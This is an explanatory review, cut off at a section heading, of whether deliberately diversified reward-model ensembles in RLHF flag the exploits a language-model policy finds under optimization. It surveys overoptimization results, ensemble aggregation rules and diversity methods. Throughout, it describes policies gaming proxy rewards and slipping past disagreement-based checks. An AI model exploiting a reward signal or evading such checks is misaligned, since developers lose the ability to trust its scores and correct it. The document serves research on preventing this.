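# Whether engineered disagreement among reward models anticipates the outputs an optimizing policy finds

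## Reward models, ensembles and the outputs a policy finds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model, called the *policy*, then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer directly. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks do not capture helpfulness, safety or tone, for which developers still need human preferences.

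A reward model is a proxy trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a policy in training tends to find *exploits*, which are poor outputs that score well. Developers often guard against exploits with an *ensemble*. They train several reward models, the *members*, and distrust a score when the members' scores are far apart. Some methods also train the members to differ. Whether this helps depends a good deal on which outputs they differ on.

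### From preference pairs to a policy

An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two outputs, and prefers one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$ and that only the difference between scores affects the choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

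Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability averaged over all the labeled pairs:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final, word-predicting layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. This is harmless for one reward model but causes problems for an ensemble.

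Next comes the policy. It starts as a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a language model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers usually approach the maximum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, but the exact solution has a simple form:

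$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each additional $\beta$ of score multiplies an output's relative probability by $e$, about 2.7, whether or not the score is correct. If the reward model overrates an output by $10\beta$, that output becomes about 22,000 times likelier than it should be, relative to correctly scored outputs.

Best-of-$n$ selection applies the same pressure without any training. The policy generates $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and only about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ is convenient for experiments, but it stays close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning can move much further from it.

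### Overoptimization

Practitioners had often noticed that too much optimization against a reward model makes a policy worse, but measuring the effect was expensive because it takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward*, which labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold reward. Because the gold reward defines true quality in this setup, they could see when the proxy's score diverged from true quality.

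They did part. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the size of the proxy and on its training data. The best-of-$n$ curve climbs, peaks at $d = a/2b$, and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy's own score goes on rising meanwhile. *Overoptimization* is the stretch past the peak. The curves were more than a convenient fit after the fact: the researchers settled on the best-of-$n$ formula with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

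Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality, as opposed to a mere levelling off, mostly to what they call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Optimization moves the outputs away from those the reward model was trained on, and the pattern it learned no longer holds there. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy would learn to write ever longer ones. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would be wasted on the noise, but the gold reward would still rise.

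The KL penalty did not cure this. In their experiments it acted like stopping the run early: the policy halted sooner on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and the curve was no higher. (They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.)

More labels do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also proved, for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

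$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ \mathrm{KL}\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The intuition is that $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ outputs, and the best of $m$ Gaussian draws beats the average by only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations. If gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would buy about 40 percent more of it. For the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so that experiment does not pin down the exact form. It does rule out anything like proportional growth, for which $R^2$ was 0.571. A developer who cannot label a way out of overoptimization has good reason to want a warning of where the reward model is unreliable.

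### Disagreement, and what to do with it

An ensemble promises such a warning. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the members' scores for one output and $\bar r$ their mean. *Disagreement* is the spread of the scores, usually their standard deviation:

$$s(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use the square of this quantity and note that an error common to all members does not affect it.

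The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, so two ensemble members can rank every pair of outputs identically and still differ by three points on every score for a prompt. That gap would look like strong disagreement but be meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the constants toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes a centering term for the same reason and says practitioners often overlook this step.

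The members' scores then have to become one reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2.$$

The mean ignores disagreement, so one member's greatly inflated score can still raise the reward. Taking the minimum blocks an exploit as long as at least one member's score is not inflated. The last rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread of the scores, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that the developer picks.

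In a gold-reward experiment with five-member ensembles, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under best-of-$n$ with either the minimum or the variance rule, up to $n = 12{,}500$. The mean did overoptimize when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. With PPO, the minimum and variance rules also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2. Eisenstein and colleagues had less encouraging results. On the two of their three tasks that used human preference labels, the rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Some PPO runs overoptimized even with an ensemble.

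Averaging alone can fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy whose reward was the average verdict of four language models on its solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose at first and then declined while the averaged reward kept rising. The evaluators were general language models that had not been trained on preference pairs, but the pattern matches the one Gao and colleagues showed.

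The three rules look like rival recipes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that they all come out of one formula. Treat the reward for an output as uncertain, with a distribution $p$; for an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal weight. Now imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$ but must pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The worst the adversary can do is

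$$\tilde r = \inf_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is an exact form of *pessimism*, which means giving a low estimate of quality wherever the evidence leaves it uncertain. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary leaves the weights unchanged, and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and $\tilde r$ is the minimum. If $p$ is Gaussian, $\tilde r$ equals the mean minus the variance over $2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty for simplicity, but say the two need not be equal.

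If eight members of a ten-model ensemble give a suspect output a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, the mean score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

The two columns agree when the adversary is weak, but when it is strong the variance rule gives a value far below −1, the lowest score any member gave. This happens because the scores fall into two clusters, which is far from a Gaussian distribution.

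If all ten members give the output a 1, the formula returns 1 for every value of $\beta$, however pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues state that their effective reward is only as informative as the distribution that goes into it. Small ensembles give at best a rough estimate of that distribution. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent. No aggregation rule can make up for a lack of disagreement, so the harder problem is getting the members to differ on the right outputs.

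### Where the members differ

Some disagreement among reward models is *incidental*, meaning that nobody introduces it deliberately or controls where it appears. Coste and colleagues used the same data and settings for every ensemble member and varied only the random seed, which fixes the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model still gave different scores after training on the same data.

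Engineered disagreement comes from a term in the training loss that rewards ensemble members for differing. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their members from LoRA modules, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. They found that random initialization alone gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. So they stacked the members' matrices and rewarded a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to be large when no member's matrix is a combination of the others'. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from the reward. Their diversity term acts on weights, and members with quite different weights may still score a given output alike. DivDis and D-BAT,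 two methods for training classifiers, instead push the members' predictions apart on unlabeled inputs.

This gives three sets of outputs. The *labeled data* are the outputs that annotators compared. Members cannot differ much on these, since the Bradley–Terry loss pulls them all toward the same labels. *Unlabeled inputs* are prompts and outputs without preference labels. A developer can collect them in advance and train members to differ on them with little loss of accuracy. *Policy outputs* are those the policy produces during or after optimization. A developer cannot collect these in advance, because they depend on the reward that the members jointly define.

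Reward models that perform similarly on one set of outputs can behave differently on another. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two of them whose base models came from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time. As reinforcement learning went on, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, so this incidental disagreement increased where it was needed, at least on average.

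Suppose training has made $s(x,y)$ large on a chosen set of unlabeled inputs, and a policy then optimizes the aggregate reward and settles on outputs from some other distribution. Engineered disagreement anticipates the policy's exploits only if $s(x,y)$ is also large on the exploits among those outputs. High disagreement on policy outputs in general would not be enough to show this. A penalty on spread steers the policy toward outputs on which ensemble members agree, so the exploits that survive are likely to be the ones with the least disagreement.

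One view is that building disagreement into an ensemble beforehand is enough, because members that differ in every way the labels permit will also differ on policy outputs the labels don't cover. The opposing view is that built-in disagreement misses what the policy finds, because optimization pushes the policy toward exactly the regions that a fixed set of inputs didn't cover. A third approach is to train the members to disagree on the policy's own outputs as training proceeds. This extends the practice of refining a reward model with new data while the policy learns, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys. A fourth is to use an adversarial policy to search for exploits first and then train the reward model on them, as *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does with about three times the compute of ordinary RLHF.

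## The case for building disagreement in before optimization

Suppose that in every labeled pair, the preferred answer was both more accurate and more confident in tone. A reward model that scores accuracy, confidence, or any mixture of the two would fit those labels. A developer who trains a single reward model gets one of these functions and cannot tell from the labels which one. An ensemble can include several of them. If the policy later writes something confident and false, a member that scores accuracy will rate it low and a member that scores confidence will rate it high, and this large disagreement can alert the developer to the problem.

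*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the *ε-optimal set* as every function whose expected loss on the labeled distribution is at most ε. When ε is small, any two functions in the set make nearly the same predictions on labeled data, so new labels from the same distribution cannot distinguish them. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to which function it has learned.

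The argument for an ensemble can go further. Assume that true quality itself fits the labels. If a member overrates some output by five points, then that member and true quality differ by five points there, and both fit the labels. So every exploit is an output on which two label-fitting functions disagree, and an ensemble that held all such functions would flag every exploit. For classifiers, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, turn this into a bound on the error of a trained model $h_1$ on new inputs $U$:

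$$\mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h^*) \;\le\; \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_t} \mathcal{L}_U(h_1, h_2).$$

Here $h^*$ is the correct function, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the set of functions that fit the labels, and $\mathcal{L}_U$ is the average difference between two functions' predictions on $U$. The inequality holds because $h^*$ is itself one of the candidates for $h_2$. Nobody can compute the left side without labels for $U$, but the right side needs none. (The assumption fails if annotators were wrong in a consistent way, since the correct function then does not fit their labels.)

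A real ensemble has perhaps five members, so they have to be well chosen. Varying only the random seed tends to produce a poor set. Gradient descent favors simple patterns, and if confidence is easier to detect than accuracy, all five members may learn to reward confidence. The extra training term is meant to make them differ. Adding it before reinforcement learning also has practical advantages. It needs no new preference labels, the reward stays fixed while the policy learns, and the members already differ when policy training starts.

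### Fitting the labels and differing elsewhere

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, puts several output layers, or *heads*, on one shared network. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i M_i.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss of each head on the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on unlabeled inputs,

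$$I_{ij} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. A head that gave every unlabeled input the same label would also bring this term to zero, so the last term keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to a preset one.

The heads are trained to be independent rather than to give opposite answers because a head that reverses another head's every answer relies on the same feature and adds nothing. If two heads each choose each of two labels half the time, their mutual information is 0.69 nats when they always agree or always disagree, and 0 when they agree on a random half of the inputs.

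DivDis then ranks the unlabeled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right.

The main test used bird photographs. In the training images, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land, while the unlabeled images mixed the combinations. Lee and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads and 16 extra labels reached 82.4 percent. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8 percent, and adding the DivDis selection step raised that only to 36.0 percent, since labels for choosing between networks help little if neither has learned the right feature.

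In a two-dimensional toy problem, 20 linear heads together covered the whole range of boundaries that the labels allowed. The method did less well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for another method, JTT, when both were tuned on group labels.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second minimizes its loss on the labeled data plus a multiple of an agreement penalty on the unlabeled inputs:

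$$\mathcal{A}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to class $c$. The bracket is the chance that the two models would name different classes if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty 1.71. If the second model drops to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. D-BAT thus rewards outright opposition, where DivDis rewards independence. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable. At the end a user can average the models or, with some labeled data from the new task, choose one.

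They prove this works in a small case. Two binary features, say color and shape, predict the label equally well in the labeled data, and the first model has learned color. If the unlabeled inputs are uniform over the combinations missing from the labeled data, the second model learns shape. The proof depends on these new combinations because without them, no disagreement could tell the two features apart.

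The D-BAT experiments used two sources of unlabeled inputs for most datasets, one matching the test distribution and one different from it. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a single ordinary model and for the better of two D-BAT models.

| Dataset | Matching: ordinary | Matching: D-BAT | Different: ordinary | Different: D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
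| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Tumor slides from a new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |
| Office and household objects | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

The right-hand columns better match the situation of a reward-model developer, who has to choose unlabeled inputs before seeing what the policy will write. Much of the benefit remained in those columns, though the gain for vehicles fell from 23 points to 8 when the unlabeled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things but no cars or trucks.

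One experiment tested whether disagreement warns of unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four D-BAT models to classify five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and to disagree on the other five. They then showed the models images from CIFAR-100, a related collection. An ordinary ensemble gave many of these unfamiliar images a class probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensemble was less than a point less accurate on familiar classes (91.2 percent against 92). Its disagreement carried over to images that weren't used in training, but nobody had searched CIFAR-100 for images that would fool it.

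Pagliardini and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. If telling labeled from unlabeled inputs is easier than learning a second feature, a model can recognize the unlabeled inputs and disagree only on those. Reward models could take the same shortcut if, for instance, all the unlabeled outputs came from one older language model with a recognizable style.

Work on these methods has continued, mostly on images. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some of the losses used to maximize disagreement are inconsistent, meaning that optimizing the loss need not maximize actual disagreement. In remote sensing, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to classify clean images correctly and to differ on blurred copies. The methods are still sensitive to the choice of unlabeled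 inputs. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis and D-BAT work best with different kinds.

### From classifiers to reward models

Both research groups built their methods for classifiers, and neither trained a reward model. The losses look easy to adapt. The Bradley–Terry model treats choosing the better of two outputs as a two-class problem, so a D-BAT penalty could push ensemble members toward opposite preferences on unlabeled pairs.

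The selection step is harder to carry over. DivDis tries to find the one correct head and discards the rest, while a pessimistic reward keeps every member. In the opening example, the confidence member would keep giving low scores to accurate but hesitant answers, and under the minimum rule the policy would need high scores from both members. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) reports that on the bird photographs, the best DivDis head reached 87.2 percent and the whole DivDis ensemble 78.3. This is only suggestive evidence that keeping every member can hurt performance, because that ensemble combined predictions by a different rule from the minimum.

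Zhai and colleagues did work with reward models, and took a route that requires no unlabeled inputs. Each member's LoRA module adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. With $\mathbf{A}$ for the stacked $A$ matrices of all the members, the diversity term rewards the ratio

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{A}\|_*}{\|\mathbf{A}\|_F},$$

the nuclear norm of $\mathbf{A}$ divided by the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The denominator stops the members from raising the ratio just by enlarging their weights. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

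The training loss does not specify where the members' scores should differ. It also applies the Bradley–Terry term only to their mean score, so one member can rank labeled pairs wrongly as long as the others make up for it. Some of the resulting spread could therefore come from members that fit the labels badly rather than from questions the labels leave open.

A single fully trained reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted human judgments of helpfulness with 68.5 percent accuracy. An ensemble of five LoRA members on the same base model reached 71.0 percent, and 72.0 percent with the diversity term. On summaries, with a much smaller base model, the term made no difference to accuracy (69.7 percent either way).

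Zhai and colleagues also tracked the spread on the policy's own outputs while the policy maximized each ensemble's mean score. Without the diversity term, the spread rose sharply as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50, so it did little to distinguish good outputs in that range from overoptimized ones between roughly 50 and 100. With the term, it rose gradually over the whole run. This is direct evidence that diversity built in before optimization can still affect the spread after the policy has changed. But the result concerns average spread, which could rise even if a few bad outputs had low spread.

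A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted the spread of the members' scores from the reward, the overoptimization disappeared in their summarization runs, which covered four seeds. Their main comparison of finished policies was with ordinary RLHF using a single reward model, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the diversity term and how much from having five members and a penalty. They add that the penalty may be too strong for good outputs close to the training data.

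### Different slopes at the same point

Better-controlled evidence comes from simulated robots. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions without trying new ones. A *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates. Training therefore pushes the policy toward unrecorded actions that the Q-function overrates, much as it pushes a language model toward outputs that a reward model overrates.

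An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, first tried training $N$ Q-functions from different starting points and using the lowest estimate. If the estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, the lowest of 10 is on average a little over 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below. The method worked well, but some tasks with a one-legged hopping robot needed 500 Q-functions.

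They traced the problem to the members' slopes. Suppose all members agree on the value of a recorded action $a$, as training on the same data encourages. For a small step of length $k$ in a direction $w$, the variance of their estimates is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s, a + k w)\big) \approx k^2\, w^{\top}\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a Q_j$ is the slope of member $j$'s estimate with respect to the action. If the members' gradients nearly coincide, the policy can move in some direction while their estimates continue to agree.

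The EDAC method adds a term that lowers the cosine similarity between every pair of members' gradients at the recorded actions. The members keep similar values at those actions, but their gradients point in different directions, so they should disagree at unrecorded actions nearby.

The hopping robot experiment is the cleanest test of engineered disagreement, because An and colleagues kept the ensemble at 50 members and changed only the weight of the diversity term. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one.

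| Recorded data | Term off | Term on (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| Partly trained policy | 7.3 | 101.6 |
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 |
| Partly trained and expert, mixed | 46.9 | 110.7 |
| Training log of a partly trained policy | 100.9 | 101.0 |
| Full training log of an expert | 105.6 | 105.4 |

When the data came from one or two finished policies, adding the term raised performance from failure to expert level. On the training logs, which contain more varied behavior, the members did as well without it. The term hurt performance on random actions, and An and colleagues left it off for that dataset in their main results. Across all 18 locomotion datasets, EDAC averaged 85.2, about the same as brute force at 84.5 and well above the previous best method at 73.7. Its advantage over brute force was that it needed fewer members, at most 50 on the hopping tasks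 compared with 200 to 500.

An and colleagues also tried directly rewarding variance in the estimates at the recorded actions. On data from an expert walking robot, the strongest version of this method gave a standard deviation of 10.6 at recorded actions and 15.1 at random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. The robot's total reward was 368 with the direct method and 5,236 with EDAC. A penalty on spread can steer a policy only if the spread is much smaller on familiar actions than on unfamiliar ones. For a reward ensemble, this favors methods that make every member fit the labels closely, as DivDis and D-BAT do.

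In the robot experiments, unlike the image experiments, a policy was optimizing against the ensemble, yet it performed well. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents EDAC as a way to get better uncertainty estimates without a very large ensemble. It is less clear that the result carries over to text. A robot's action is a short list of numbers, so a small step away from a recorded action has a clear meaning. There is no obvious equivalent for a string of words, and a language model policy under long optimization may end up far from any labeled output.

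### Disagreement without a diversity term

If ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds already help, deliberately diverse members ought to help more. In 2023, Coste and colleagues supplied the main evidence that seed differences alone help, using an ensemble of five members. The members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

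Under best-of-$n$, optimizing against the ensembles gave a gold reward about 30 percent higher than optimizing against a single reward model did on average, and about 75 percent higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. PPO still needed a small KL penalty, so even in this favorable experiment part of the protection came from keeping the policy near its starting point. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

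They also recorded the members' variance during PPO. With the noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean score, but only about 20 percent when the reward included a variance penalty. Accidental disagreement therefore seems to grow as the policy exploits individual members. The smaller increase under the penalty is ambiguous on its own, because variance would also stay low if the policy had found outputs that all five members overrated. The higher gold scores under the penalty are evidence against this explanation here.

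Later work has mostly tried to get the same benefit with less compute. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring heads on one shared language model and took the minimum of their scores. The resulting policy did about as well on the gold reward as one trained against three separate models.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) reran the mean, minimum and variance rules with four reward models that differed only in random seed, and found that scoring took four times as long as with one model. Their alternative trains several specialized sub-networks, called experts, inside one reward model and then averages the experts' weights. The policy trained with the best version beat the policy trained with the mean-score ensemble in 22.0 percent of head-to-head comparisons, lost in 17.6 percent and tied in the rest. With four active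 experts per token instead of six, the policy lost to the ensemble's more often than it won. The merged model keeps some of the benefit of diversity, but it returns a single score, so no disagreement remains to serve as a warning.

### Which directions vary

A simple case shows how much the early approach takes for granted. With several scoring heads on one shared model, as in the design of Ahmed and colleagues, each head's score is a weighted sum of the same features $\phi(y)$ of the output, so $r_i(y) = w_i^{\top}\phi(y)$ apart from a constant. The squared disagreement is then

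$$s^2(y) = \phi(y)^{\top}\, \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\, \phi(y).$$

With $k$ heads, the matrix in the middle has rank at most $k-1$, so five heads can disagree along at most four directions in a feature space that often has thousands of dimensions. If a change in the output moves its features orthogonal to these directions, every head's score changes by the same amount and the disagreement doesn't change. Separately trained models are less restricted because each can learn its own features, but a handful of them still represents only a few of the functions that fit the labels.

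EDAC's objective leaves a similar gap. It is fully met when the members' gradients average to zero, and two opposed groups of gradients can do that with no variance in any perpendicular direction. An and colleagues argue that the gradients in a large ensemble will spread out evenly, which is more plausible for a robot with a few joints than for five reward models scoring text.

Choosing ensemble members that look different does not always prevent exploitation. The four evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* came from four different model families, and the policy still learned to exploit their average. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that variety in seeds or models does not guarantee variety in the errors that optimization reaches. DivDis and D-BAT get their variety from the unlabeled inputs, Zhai and colleagues from the adapter weights, and EDAC from the slopes at recorded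 actions. All of these methods assume that any exploit the policy finds will lie along a direction in which the members already vary.

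## The case that built-in disagreement misses what the policy finds

The opposing view is that this assumption is false, because training moves a policy toward high scores wherever they lie, even in directions where the developer did not make the reward models disagree.

No single paper makes the whole argument, but several supply its steps. Optimization selects outputs for their high scores, and such outputs are rare under any distribution a developer could fix beforehand. A diversity term constrains the ensemble's reward models only on the outputs where training evaluates it. On other outputs, their scores depend on what they inherited from a common base model, so all of them can give the same badly wrong score.

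### How rare the policy's outputs are

The first and least disputed step in the argument is that optimization moves a policy away from the data its reward model was trained on. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe strong optimization as pushing a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) observed a video generator move outside its reward model's data within a few hundred updates.

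The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the policy than under the reference model. At a divergence of 50, a typical output is about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, times likelier under the policy. Collecting unlabeled inputs by sampling from the reference model would almost never turn up such an output.

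Encouraging disagreement on a broader set of inputs might help. In *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019) train an ensemble to fit its labels while maximizing the variance of its predictions on inputs from a second distribution $Q$. Since nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, they take $Q$ to be uniform over all possible inputs. They prove that this choice minimizes the largest KL divergence any new distribution could have from $Q$. With $N$ possible inputs, that largest value is $\log N$.

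On regression tasks, including 38 datasets on how proteins bind to DNA, the method improved both predictions and uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs. Text is a much less favorable setting. For outputs of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log N$ is about 1,080, and nearly every uniform sample is gibberish, so uniform sampling, the best choice for the worst case, is close to useless.

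However, an output's rarity doesn't by itself show that built-in disagreement will miss it, so the argument also depends on its other two steps. A reward model responds to features of an output, and a new output can have familiar features. If training on short summaries led one ensemble member to reward length and another to penalize it, they may well disagree about a long legal memo too.

### Where the diversity term acts

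Jain and colleagues warn that an ensemble trained to differ only on its training data may behave in any way far from that data. With four or five networks, the predictions can coincide there by chance, which they call uncertainty collapse. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, argue that methods that reward variance on synthetic inputs have a similar problem, because the variance does not generalize to every unfamiliar input a model can meet. On a two-dimensional toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, they show that every network in an ordinary ensemble learned a roughly straight boundary, and that the networks agreed fully in two corners of the plane that contained no data.

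Reward models may also agree because they start from the same pretrained model. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made each ensemble member from a copy of one pretrained language model, gave it a random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the comparisons. The members' variance had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's error, measured against a reward model trained on all the human labels. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a base model, and conjectured that staying close to the base reduces both the number of labels needed and the diversity of the ensemble.

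Eisenstein and colleagues could test this suspicion because they had pretrained five base models that differed only in random seed. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, others built on the same base also overrated the winner, while those built on different bases scored it markedly lower. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five reward models built on one base raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of five built on different bases raised it to 90 percent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the remaining exploits to the policy's ability to move to areas where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner."

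### The linear case

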